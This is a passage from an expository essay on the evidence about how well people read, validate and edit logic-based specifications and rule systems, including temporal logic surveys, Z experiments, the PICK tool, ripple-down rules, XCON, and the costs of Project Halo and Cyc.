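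Over two years, the team surveyed three classes of students and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The groups got 15% to 24% of answers wrong when describing a formula in English, and 28% to 47% wrong when writing a formula for an English sentence. The researchers had the lowest error rate in both tasks.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out `always`. When reading formulas, people also assumed an `always` that wasn't there. For example, one formula meant "if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now", but several students and researchers took it to apply whenever the light came on.

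The operator `until` confused people because the English word has several meanings. In linear temporal logic, "x until y" requires that y happens at some point and that x holds up to then. About half of one class thought that x could continue forever without y ever happening. Other people thought that x had to stop when y began. In their 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues show how everyday English encourages this confusion. If a robot's motor is on until the robot reaches its destination, listeners assume that the motor then stops. But if a robot won't leave its dock until its battery is full, it may still stay there afterwards. The word `not` in a logic program can mislead readers in the same way.

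Later surveys by the same team compared several tasks. Participants in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included 31 students who had only read a textbook and 24 people reached through a research symposium on temporal logic. The two groups answered different questions, so the figures are best compared within each column.

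| Task | Wrong answers, students | Wrong answers, symposium group |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 27% | 8% |
| Describe a formula in English | 48% | 20% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 66% | 34% |

Both groups found it easiest to check a single trace and hardest to write a formula. Even the specialists got a third of their formulas wrong, so a reader can't assume that a specification means what its author intended.

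### Trained readers of Z

Psychologists have long known that people make systematic errors with words such as "if" and "not". In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire asked whether formal notation prevents these errors, using Z, a language based on logic and set theory for specifying software. In *Formal methods*, Loomes and Vinter (1996) reported preliminary experiments in which people misread formal descriptions in much the same way as they misread ordinary sentences.

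*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot) describes four larger experiments with 120 people who knew Z and had training in logic. Most were university staff, and the rest were students and software professionals. One experiment tested inferences from if-then rules. In a task about a nuclear reactor, the rule was that if the coolant is too hot, the program does not report the reactor's status as "Ok". Participants learned that the status was not "Ok" and had to say what followed about the coolant's temperature. The right answer was "nothing", because something else might have changed the status.

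The experiment used four kinds of inference. The table below illustrates them with a rule from the parking example, "if a person has an unpaid fine, the person is barred", and gives the results from the Z tasks.

| The reader also learns that | What follows in Z | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has an unpaid fine | Ben is barred | 98% |
| Ana is not barred | Ana has no unpaid fine | 83% |
| Ben is barred | nothing about fines | 85% |
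| Ana has no unpaid fine | nothing about whether she is barred | 73% |

Trained readers almost never failed to apply a rule forwards. They had more trouble when they had to reason backwards or recognise that no conclusion followed. Several people often made the same mistake, so Vinter and colleagues worried that co-workers reviewing each other's work might all miss it. In a pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one simple piece of Z into English.

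Familiar subject matter did not reliably help people answer correctly. In the experiment on if-then rules, people scored 90% on realistic tasks and 79% on abstract ones about shapes and colours. In the other experiments, people given abstract tasks did better on many of the questions. Realistic content can help readers see what a rule means, but it can also lead them to answer from what they already know about the subject, such as reactors, instead of from the rule.

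The last two rows of the table have different answers in the original permit program, where negation as failure turns "if" into "if and only if". The conclusions that Ben has an unpaid fine and that Ana isn't barred are fallacies in Z but correct in the program. Logic programs may therefore suit people's reasoning habits better than Z does, at least when the rules are complete. The Z experiments did not test this, and reading "if" as "if and only if" would still mislead someone who had overlooked a second rule, such as the one that bars people with suspended licences.

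### Applying a rule and validating a specification

These results look worse than those for learned logic programs, where students with some training applied short rules fairly well. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Let $\varphi$ be a specification, $\tau$ a trace and $W$ the set of traces that people want. The sign $\models$ means "satisfies". A person who applies the specification to a case has to answer

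$$\text{does } \tau \models \varphi \text{ hold?}$$

A person who validates it has to answer

$$\text{is } \tau \in W \text{ for every } \tau \text{ such that } \tau \models \varphi?$$

The first question concerns one trace, while the second concerns every trace the specification permits, and there may be very many. For example, a robot that can stay put or move in one of four directions at each of 30 steps has $5^{30}$ possible paths, or about $10^{21}$. Nobody can check these one by one, so a person must either find an argument that covers them all or happen to think of one that fails.

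Other evidence fits this explanation. The symposium group got only 8% of the questions about single traces wrong. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the first temporal logic surveys and found that people judged single traces more accurately than Siu's participants judged whole specifications. Even in those surveys, people had more difficulty with traces that violated a formula. In a group of 11 students, right answers about such traces did not significantly outnumber wrong ones.

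The participants also differed in training. The students who read learned programs had all taken a course on Prolog, while most of the capture-the-flag players had little or no training in logic. None of these experiments gave the same people both tasks with the same rules, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the task.

Logic programs also need validation. For a given set of facts, the permit program has only one set of conclusions, so the reader doesn't have to imagine many possible behaviours. But a lawyer who approves the rules has to consider every resident who might apply. To catch the faulty rule about abandoned babies, for example, a reader has to think of a baby whose parents are unknown. Answer set programs with several stable models are even closer to temporal specifications, because the reader must consider every model.

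Where people can write down a requirement precisely, a computer can compare a long specification with that short requirement, and people need to validate only the requirement. A defender of formal methods might therefore object that a computer should do the validating. It could have done so in capture the flag, because the researchers had defined exactly what counts as winning. Hurley and colleagues accept this, but explain that winning stood in for aims that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

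### Training and better displays

Both teams that ran capture-the-flag experiments think people might do better with different training. Courses in formal methods mostly teach students to write specifications and prove things about them, with little practice in finding what a specification wrongly permits. Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, and Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers and compliance officers, who look for such gaps for a living. Neither team has yet tried its suggestion.

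The Z studies suggest that a short course may not be enough. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that gives people practice on the known misconceptions. The tutor applies a typical mistake to a correct formula, such as removing `always`, and uses the result as a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. If a learner chooses it, the tutor shows a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas, and later questions return to the same misconception. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. This error rate shows that the misconceptions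 persist among users, but not whether the tutor corrects them. Testing that would require comparing people who used the tutor with similar people who spent the same time on ordinary exercises.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two aids for people who do not know the logic: a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to part of the formula, and software that draws the formula as a timeline. Tests of such aids should measure how accurately people check formulas as well as which display they prefer, because the capture-the-flag players liked the English version best but did no better with it.

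The most promising results come from a tool called PICK, which lets people judge examples instead of formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built it for cases where a language model has drafted several candidate expressions from an English description. PICK finds concrete cases on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each case without having to read the candidates. In normal use, PICK drops a candidate after two answers that count against it.

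For temporal logic, a computer can find such cases systematically. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes one method for finite traces. The method turns each of two formulas into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it. It then combines these into a third automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the two disagree. If the third automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, asking the user about any trace it accepts will eliminate one of the formulas, whichever answer the user gives.

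The PICK team first tested their tool on regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of text strings, such as all valid times of day. They recruited people online who had programming experience and knew regular expressions, and assigned 50 to each of three groups. One group chose from a list of four candidates, as they might after asking a language model for suggestions. The other two classified examples, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. The table shows how many people in each group reached the right answer.

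| Pattern | Chose from the list | Examples, list visible | Examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Classifying examples gave significantly better results for the words and the dates, but for times only when the list was hidden. For variable names, the difference was not significant. Being able to see the list made no significant difference to people who classified examples.

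The result for dates needs some caution. None of the four candidates was correct, so the right answer was to reject them all. A person who classified examples carelessly could also have rejected them all and scored as correct.

PICK also significantly improved accuracy on access-control policies, the rules that determine who may open or change what. This is the closest test to logic programming, since programmers also use Datalog for access control. For linear temporal logic, the new participants knew almost nothing about the logic but were as accurate as people in the earlier surveys who had studied it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the regular expression trial because the two groups took part in separate studies and did different tasks. Prasad and colleagues report that the new participants typically classified 8 examples when there were three candidates and 13 when there were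 nine.

PICK and the path-drawing exercise both use examples, but Hurley and colleagues let participants choose them, so a participant could draw three winning paths and never think of the losing one. PICK's software chooses examples that separate one candidate from another. This works best when at least one candidate is right, because the examples that distinguish the candidates may not reveal a mistake they all share.

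The method does not work for every logic program. It needs a language in which a machine can always decide whether two expressions are equivalent, which is impossible for Horn clause programs with function symbols in general. But a machine could still search for a small set of facts on which two versions of a program disagree. Given the faulty and the repaired rules for abandoned babies, it could produce the case of a baby whose parents are unknown, and a lawyer could say whether that baby should be a citizen.

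## How easily people change large sets of rules

When a lawyer decides that a rule wrongly denies citizenship to an abandoned baby, somebody has to correct the rule. Advocates of logic programming expect this to be easy. Sergot and colleagues write that people can readily modify knowledge written as a logic program to fix errors, add detail or keep up with changes over time, partly because a reader can understand each statement independently of the others. In most other programming languages, an instruction's effect can depend on what ran before it, because earlier instructions can change the values it uses.

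The parking program shows the argument at its best. Suppose again that the town's by-law exempts people who have appealed against a fine, and that Ben, who has appealed, complains that he has no permit. The proof that he is barred uses only line 5, which records his fine, and line 7, which bars anyone with an unpaid fine. The fine is real, so the fault must lie in line 7. A programmer adds a condition to it and records the appeal:

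```
barred(X) :- unpaid_fine(X), not appealed(X).            % 7, corrected
appealed(ben).
```

The correction takes effect at the next query, for Ben and anyone else whose appeal is on record. If the town used a neural network, it would probably have to retrain the network and check that its other decisions were still right.

### Finding the rule to change

Ben's case is easy to diagnose because the programmer can inspect the proof of the wrong conclusion. A missing conclusion is harder to diagnose because there is no proof. If Carla qualifies for a permit but doesn't get one, the cause could be a missing fact, a condition that is too strict or a rule that nobody wrote. The programmer has to check every way Carla could have got a permit to find where each one fails.

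In *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) disputes the assumption that people can quickly see and fix flaws in knowledge once they have expressed it at a high enough level. Some of the work he reviews supports his doubts. A program called HT4 and its predecessor found unnoticed errors in published theories about how nerves and glands interact, using data that the theories' own authors had published to support them.

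HT4 treats a theory as a network of influences. In one of Menzies's illustrations, two economists disagree about whether higher foreign sales raise or lower company profits. Given that foreign sales rose and domestic sales fell, the program looks for chains of influence that explain three observations: higher investor confidence, more wage restraint and lower inflation. It can explain all three if it assumes that profits rose, but only two if it assumes that they fell. These theories aren't logic programs, but each influence is at least as easy to read as a Horn clause. The errors are hard to see because they appear only when someone combines many influences and compares the result with data.

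### When an edit spreads

Some edits in the nationality project were easy, but others were not. Under section 48, a parent who dies before a child's birth can still count as a qualifying parent in certain circumstances. The team handled this by adding rules without changing the existing ones.

Section 47, on children who become legitimate when their parents marry, caused much more work, because `parent` now needed a date. In the notation of the earlier examples, the rules for qualifying parents changed from

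```
qualifying_parent(X, Date) :- parent(Z, X), british_citizen(Z, Date).
qualifying_parent(X, Date) :- parent(Z, X), settled_in_uk(Z, Date).
```

to

```
qualifying_parent(X, Date) :- parent(Z, X, Date), british_citizen(Z, Date).
qualifying_parent(X, Date) :- parent(Z, X, Date), settled_in_uk(Z, Date).
```

Every other rule that mentioned a parent needed the same change. Somebody had to choose the right date for each rule, so search-and-replace could not have done this safely. The right date is the child's birth for section 1(1), but a later date for section 1(3), which lets some children register after a parent becomes a citizen.

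A programmer who overlooks one of these rules may get no clear warning. Logic programming systems treat `parent` with two arguments and `parent` with three as different predicates. Many Prolog systems stop with an error when they reach an undefined predicate. An answer set solver treats a condition that uses one as false, perhaps with a warning, so any `not` in front of it succeeds. Many ordinary programming languages catch such mismatches before the program runs, as do Datalog systems that require programmers to declare their predicates.

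Sergot and colleagues found the program fairly simple to restructure while it was small. Once it had hundreds of rules and dozens of predicates, even a minor change was not always easy. Whether a change required major restructuring was "largely a matter of luck", and usually depended on whether they had chosen a convenient predicate at the start. One page later, they list ease of modification among the advantages of logic. Both statements can be true if a rule is easy to change only when the existing predicates already make the distinctions that the change needs. For example, the original `parent` predicate had no place for a date, so adding one required changing more than a single rule.

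The team met these difficulties while translating a fixed text, but a program in use also has to follow changes in the law. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that legislatures amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals, and say that the difficulty of adapting legal rule systems had limited their practical use.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, had a much larger set of rules in XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble the components of a customer's computer order. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so the company developed a new rule language, RIME, and began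 to write XCON's successor in it.

Some of this work was unavoidable, because a configuration program has to keep up with the manufacturer's products. XCON also kept working through so many changes, which shows that people could edit it. But the upkeep troubled the company enough to justify a rewrite. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem a "nightmare". They say a major difficulty with large rule-based systems is that nobody has clearly specified what each rule is for, which makes the rules hard to understand and modify.

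*RIME* (Bachant, 1988) describes the new language as a programming methodology that helps people design and develop an expert system. XCON was by then in extensive daily use, but Bachant thought its task was still not understood well enough for anyone to design a tool that would gather its rules from experts. The XCON team divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain.

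The 1987 assessment could only forecast how much easier the new version might be to maintain, because that version was unfinished. It also compared two rule languages, so it provides little evidence about whether rules are easier to change than ordinary code.

XCON is weaker evidence about logic programs than its size suggests, because it consisted of production rules. A production rule has a condition and an action, and the action can change the stored facts. Suppose one rule puts any disk drive without a cabinet into cabinet A, and another puts it into cabinet B. Whichever rule runs first gives the drive a cabinet, so the other no longer applies. In a logic program, one rule could conclude that the drive fits in A and another that it fits in B, and both conclusions would stand.

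OPS5, the language behind XCON, chose among competing rules by built-in criteria, such as how recent the matching facts were and how many tests each rule contained, so adding a condition to a rule could also make it run earlier. Programmers could choose between two built-in strategies but couldn't write their own. Some of XCON's conditions served only to control the order of work. For example, one rule about whether a disk drive could go into a cabinet first checked that the program had reached the step of mounting components in containers.

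Prolog programmers have to think about the order of rules, but Datalog and answer set programmers don't. A large program in any of the three families can still be hard to change if it has long chains of rules that depend on one another's conclusions.

### Grouping rules and naming their purpose

*A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems* (Jacob and Froscher, 1990) presents a method meant to limit the effects of such dependence. It uses an algorithm to divide the rules into groups automatically, and concentrates on the facts that carry information from one group to another. In the parking program, one group could contain the rules about who is barred, and another the rule about permits. Only the conclusion `barred` passes between them, so a programmer who reorganises the first group has to check the second only if the meaning of `barred` changes.

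Yen and colleagues instead separate what a rule is for from how the program carries it out. In their system, CLASP, one rule might call for an operation named `Display-Status` whenever the driver opens the car door. Pieces of code called methods carry out the operation by checking for low tyre pressure, low brake fluid and so on. To add another warning, a programmer writes a new method without changing the rule. Programmers also state explicitly how CLASP should choose among several applicable methods, which removes some of the hidden ordering that production systems rely on. Yen and colleagues support these claims with a simple example, not with records of people maintaining a large system.

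### Ripple-down rules

Another remedy, called ripple-down rules, came from a medical laboratory. When experts come across a mistake, they correct it by adding an exception. The method grew out of the frustration of the people who maintained Garvan ES1, an expert system that added comments to patients' biochemistry reports and needed continuous maintenance from 1984 until at least 1989.

Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains the method with animals. Suppose the first rule classifies any animal that croaks as a frog, and an expert then comes across a toad, which also croaks. She does not rewrite the frog rule. Instead she compares the toad with the frog that originally prompted the rule and picks a feature that distinguishes them, such as the toad's short back legs. The software then attaches an exception to the frog rule:

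```
Does it croak?
├── yes: frog
│   └── except if it has short back legs: toad       (new)
└── no: does it have black spots?
    └── yes: leopard
        └── except if it is black: panther
```

The exception applies only to animals that reach the frog rule, so it cannot affect leopards or panthers. The software also stores each case that prompted a rule, and checks after every change that these cases still get the right answer. It can't check cases that nobody has stored, so a frog with unusually short back legs would now count as a toad until an expert noticed and added another exception.

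The stored cases need maintenance too. If a laboratory changes its advice, the right answer to an old case may change. People who use one body of knowledge to maintain another have to maintain the first one as well, which Menzies calls the recursive maintenance problem.

Pathology laboratories have long used the method. The first system in routine use, PEIRS, had 2,000 rules, according to *Paul Compton's home page*. By 2009, 14 laboratories had built about 100 sets of rules with a commercial system called Labwizard, which had processed an estimated 30 million patient reports. Richards reports that an expert took about a minute on average to add a rule, regardless of the size of the set, even when it held several thousand rules. In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011) studied several years of activity logs from the company that makes Labwizard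 and found that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them very quickly, whatever the size or age of the rule set.

This is good evidence that people can keep extending a large set of rules, because it comes from experts using the software in their own work. But the time needed to add a rule doesn't show whether the rule was right, and the logs cover only users of one company's software. Compton, who helped devise the method, and his colleagues also say they assume, but haven't shown, that its ease encouraged experts to continue.

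Easier editing makes individual rules harder to read. The panther rule tests only whether an animal is black, but it applies only to animals that have black spots and don't croak. A reader has to collect these conditions from the whole path through the tree. In the purest form of the method, nobody deletes or changes a rule, so old mistakes stay in the tree with exceptions added to correct them.

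Some corrections also have to be made in more than one place. In a version that allows several conclusions per case, one rule may classify the toad as a frog because it croaks, and another because it eats flies. Each rule then needs an exception, although commercial software can add the second one automatically. According to Richards, repeated correction has not been a major problem in practice, since experts usually reach a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases.

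Edits to ripple-down rules stay local partly because rules in the basic version don't use one another's conclusions. Beydoun and Hoffmann developed a nested version in which experts can define a concept such as "mammal" and use it to define others. Richards notes that changing one concept can then change another, and that the developers reported trouble keeping the whole rule set consistent. The nationality team had similar trouble with "parent of". When many rules share a predicate, a programmer can correct many decisions with one edit, but may also change decisions nobody had considered.

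Ripple-down rules can also correct a system that isn't made of rules. The other system's answer stands unless a rule overrides it. Compton lists research that used ripple-down rules this way to improve the detection of duplicate invoices and, in 2023, to correct a machine-learned model of credit risk that had been trained on too few examples of certain cases. A bank could fix particular errors without retraining its model, so this benefit of rules is available even when only part of the system is a logic program.

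### Computing what an edit changes

A computer can help with edits that spread by working out which decisions they affect, a technique known as change-impact analysis. Suppose the parking program also decides who gets a free bus pass:

```
bus_pass(X) :- resident(X), not barred(X).
```

The town now adds line 8, which bars people with suspended driving licences. Leaving appeals aside, four facts about a person matter: whether they are a resident, own a car, have an unpaid fine and have a suspended licence. These allow 16 combinations. If a computer runs the old and new programs on all of them, it finds two on which the programs differ:

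| Resident | Owns a car | Unpaid fine | Suspended licence | Parking permit | Bus pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes | loses it | loses it |
| yes | no | no | yes | never had one | loses it |

The town meant to take parking permits from suspended drivers, but it probably did not mean to take bus passes from people who have just lost the right to drive. Someone reading line 8 would not see this effect, and tests of the permit rule would not reveal it.

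Most real programs allow too many combinations to list, so the computer needs a more efficient search. Amazon designed its access-control language Cedar to support this kind of analysis. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests, and the system allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Adding a permitting policy therefore never removes access, and adding a forbidding policy never grants it. For more complicated edits, software can translate the old and new policies into logical formulas and have a solver look for a request that gets different decisions under the two versions. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the edit changes no decisions.

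This works partly because Cedar is much more restricted than a general logic programming language. Its policies can't use one another's conclusions, so they can't form recursive definitions like the one for ancestors. For recursive Datalog programs, no procedure can determine in every case whether two versions give the same results for every possible set of facts.

The town could still run both versions of its program on its current records and list everyone who gets a different decision, as it could with two versions of an ordinary program or a neural network. A restricted formal language would also let it search systematically through cases that aren't in the records, such as a resident with a suspended licence, before any such person has applied.

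Someone still has to decide whether each change is right. Judging concrete cases may help, since participants in the PICK trials chose access-control policies more accurately when they did this. But they were choosing among candidate policies, not reviewing changes to a large set of rules already in use.

### Comparing logic with code and written instructions

The evidence from XCON, the pathology laboratories and the nationality project does not show that logic programs are easier to change than the alternatives, because nobody made the same changes to a matching version in ordinary code or plain English.

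Good programmers can get some of the same benefits in other languages. In Python, for example, a programmer could define who is barred in a single function, keep a test for every past mistake and record which conditions led to each decision. The town would then correct Ben's case by changing that function, much as it did by changing line 7.

Written instructions for a language model may be even easier to edit. A clerk with no programming experience could add the sentence "People with suspended driving licences are also barred." A capable model might recognise that the town did not mean to take away their bus passes. But the clerk would have to test the model to find out whether it did, and test again whenever the town changed the instructions or the model.

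A controlled trial could give people the same regulations in all three forms and ask them to make the same amendments. It should measure how long each amendment takes and how many decisions people change by mistake or fail to change. Some amendments should only add an exception, while others should require a distinction that the original rules lack, as the clause on marriage did in the nationality project. A trial of only the first kind would leave out the changes that gave Sergot and colleagues the most trouble.

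## What hand-built knowledge bases have cost

The parking program takes a few minutes to write, but critics of logic programming say that writing rules for a whole field of knowledge takes so long, and needs such rare skills, that it is seldom worthwhile. The best evidence comes from two projects that built knowledge bases, which are stores of facts and rules about a subject that a machine can reason with. Project Halo put parts of science textbooks into formal languages, and Cyc tried to do the same for common sense.

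### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The problem became well known through expert systems, programs that apply knowledge from human specialists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls DENDRAL, which Stanford researchers began in the 1960s, the first of these. It worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and its success persuaded people that such a program needs extensive, explicit knowledge of its field as well as a general method of reasoning. Somebody therefore had to get that knowledge from chemists and put it into the program. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, who had worked on DENDRAL, described this step as the bottleneck in building expert systems, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

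One cause is that experts cannot state much of what they know, and textbooks leave out what readers already know. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives everyday examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Hardly anyone writes such things down, because telling them to another adult would be confusing or insulting, so a machine cannot work them out from a text such as a furniture catalogue.

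Somebody also has to choose the predicates. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, point out that "contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". Suppose a programmer uses one predicate for both:

```
contains(bottle, wine).
contains(wine, alcohol).
liquid(wine).
liquid(alcohol).

can_pour_out(Y, X) :- contains(X, Y), liquid(Y).
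```

The rule correctly implies that someone can pour the wine out of the bottle, but it also implies that someone can pour the alcohol out of the wine. Separate predicates for the two meanings of `contains` would solve the problem. The programmer has to notice the difference first, and the change is harder to make once hundreds of other rules depend on `contains`.

Exceptions add more work. Lenat's example is that people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. This isn't true in the dark or during heart surgery, and a programmer who adds these exceptions will soon think of others, such as masks and blindness.

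Finally, the people who test the result need to know both the subject and the logic. In chemistry, for example, they need enough chemistry to see that an answer is wrong and enough logic to trace it to the rule that caused it. Few people can do both. Chaudhri and colleagues attribute some past successes in formalising basic ideas, such as time and space, to a handful of "ontological prodigies". The student who spent two months on the British Nationality Act had the advantage of starting from written rules.

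### A chemistry exam for machines

Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, conceived Project Halo to develop a machine that could answer questions across the sciences. UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* describes the project's pilot, begun in 2002, from the winning team's point of view. The pilot gave three teams similar funding and four months to formalise the same 70 or so pages of a college chemistry textbook. The systems then took an exam that the teams had not seen, with 169 questions if the parts of longer questions are counted separately. It followed the style of the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take to earn college credit. The systems also had to explain their answers in English, and three chemists marked both answers and explanations.

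The winning team consisted of the research institute SRI International, the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing. The other two teams were Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, and the German company Ontoprise. Only Ontoprise's reasoning engine was based on logic programming, but the other teams also used formal languages, and all three faced the problem of writing the knowledge down.

According to Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010), in *Project Halo Update*, the pilot's three systems answered between 30% and 50% of the exam questions correctly. The best system earned the equivalent of a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, enough for credit at some leading universities. That score assumes it would have done as well on the rest of the syllabus, which nobody had encoded. Encoding the 70 pages cost each team about $700,000, or $10,000 a page. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10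 million. Mark Greaves, who joined the project in 2005, saw this cost as one of the pilot's two big shortcomings, according to Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*.

After the exam, the teams examined every lost mark. The main finding, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, was that the systems failed chiefly because the knowledge engineers, who wrote the rules, did not understand enough chemistry. The winning team had employed four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws, working backwards from each conclusion to the reasoning behind it. The engineers then turned this summary into rules. Cycorp and Ontoprise had relied on their engineers to learn the chemistry. There were only three teams, and they used different software, so nobody can say how much the chemists contributed.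 But both losing teams said they would involve subject experts if they did it again.

The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group also reports that the systems could not reflect on their own reasoning. All three failed a question about phenol, a very weak acid. It asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution and whether the result was acceptable. Chemists usually estimate the concentration of hydrogen ions in a weak acid from its strength $K_a$ and its concentration $C$:

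$$[\mathrm{H^+}] \approx \sqrt{K_a C} = \sqrt{1.3 \times 10^{-10} \times 10^{-5}} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-8}.$$

This gives a pH of about 7.4. But pure water has a pH of 7 at room temperature, and adding an acid can only lower it, so the result is impossible. The formula ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, which matter when there is so little acid. Including them gives

$$[\mathrm{H^+}] \approx \sqrt{K_a C + 10^{-14}} \approx 1.06 \times 10^{-7},$$

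or a pH of about 6.97. To answer the question, a system needs to know when the usual formula breaks down as well as the formula itself. The same question therefore shows how exceptions increase the work, since many formulas in a textbook have limits of this kind.

The explanations scored lower than the answers. Cycorp's system could automatically put any step of a proof into English, but some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and the markers complained that trivial steps obscured the important chemistry. A complete proof that a machine can easily check may still be a poor explanation for a person. The other teams wrote text by hand to go with their rules. Ontoprise had 345 rules for answering questions and added 138 just to explain the answers. Making the explanations readable therefore took extra work, even though the systems reasoned in logic.

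### Letting scientists enter the knowledge

The Austin group compared the situation to the early days of computing, when few people could write programs. Languages such as Fortran then let scientists write their own, and Halo's second phase tried to do the same for knowledge bases. *Enabling Experts to Build Knowledge Bases from Science Textbooks* (Chaudhri, John and colleagues, 2007) described the plan for scientists to encode about 50 pages each of physics, chemistry and biology, using software called AURA.

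Scientists using AURA mostly draw diagrams instead of writing rules. A biologist might connect a eukaryotic cell to a nucleus and a chromosome with arrows labelled "has part", then draw an arrow labelled "is inside" from the chromosome to the nucleus. AURA turns the diagram into a logical rule that every eukaryotic cell has a nucleus with a chromosome inside it.

AURA also fills in details that scientists leave out. If a chemist marks two water molecules in a diagram as the same molecule, AURA treats their hydrogen ions as the same too, although nothing in the knowledge base implies it. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that this step is unsound, but say that mistakes were rare in practice and that the convenience was worth it. AURA therefore gained some of its ease of use by giving up soundness, one of the main guarantees of a hard reasoning language.

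An outside company, BBN Technologies, ran the evaluation. Nine people, three in each science and mostly graduates or graduate students, received 20 hours of training and spent about 120 hours entering knowledge. The researchers compared them with three scientists who had worked closely with AURA's developers for months. The biologists' results suggested that time mattered a great deal, so the researchers gave one of the better new biologists more time and had an experienced biologist start again with less.

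| Who built the biology knowledge base | Hours | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 120 | 21% |
| The same user, after more time | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced user, limited time | 120 | 60% |
| Experienced user | about 600 | 76% |

Each row describes one knowledge base, so differences between individuals could account for part of the pattern. The scores also overstate AURA's overall performance, because the researchers had selected 50 new questions that suited its abilities. On the full set of new questions, the experienced users' knowledge bases scored 47% in biology and 18% in chemistry. For physics, the paper's chart gives 36% and its text more than 40%. The people asking the questions had to rephrase them in simplified English, and they knew the right answers, which made it easier to tell when a rephrasing had worked.

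AURA and the pilot covered many of the same chemistry topics, so their results can be roughly compared. The pilot's engineers scored between 30% and 50% on unseen questions, while an experienced chemist using AURA scored 18%. The exams and marking differed, but these figures are no evidence that the new method matched the old one in chemistry.

The results in biology were more encouraging. Three biologists in India, trained by outside professionals instead of AURA's developers, built a shared knowledge base from the same 44 pages. It answered 75% of all the new questions. Gunning and colleagues say the biologists spent about as much time in total as the three new users in the main trial, which comes to about 360 hours, or 8 hours a page. Even at $100 an hour, that would be about $800 a page, less than a tenth of the pilot's cost. This estimate leaves out the years spent building AURA and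 its developers' support.

The project then extended the biology work to much more of the textbook, aiming to encode about 315 pages. Chaudhri, Elenius and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative analysis of knowledge representation and reasoning requirements*, estimate that the resulting knowledge base, KB Bio 101, took at least 12 person-years to build and contains over 100,000 axioms, or basic statements. If the 12 person-years went into those 315 pages, each page took nearly 70 hours, many times longer than in the Indian trial. The later team may have encoded each page more thoroughly, but the trial's hours per page still aren't a safe basis for a budget.

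### Cyc

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984 because they thought language understanding and machine learning were stuck. In "the box is in the pen", for example, "pen" must mean an enclosure for animals or children, because a box does not fit into a writing pen. Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle such cases, so a machine needed common sense before it could learn from text. He and Shepherd therefore planned to supply that common sense by writing roughly a million axioms by hand. They expected this to be enough for Cyc to start gathering further knowledge by reading and learning in the mid-1990s.

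In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had taken a person-century of work and had about 100,000 concepts and a million axioms. Yuxi Liu's history of the project gives much larger totals: 2,000 person-years, $200 million and about 30 million assertions (Liu's summary, reposted in Tsai 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). Lenat's figures cover only the first 11 years, so they cannot confirm these totals. If both are right, and the work continued until Lenat's death in 2023, an average of nearly 70 people must have worked on Cyc after 1995, compared with nine before.

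| Knowledge base | Effort in person-years | Statements | Statements per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc to 1995 (Lenat) | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Cyc in total (Liu) | 2,000 | 30 million | 15,000 |
| KB Bio 101 (Chaudhri and colleagues) | at least 12 | over 100,000 | about 8,000 |

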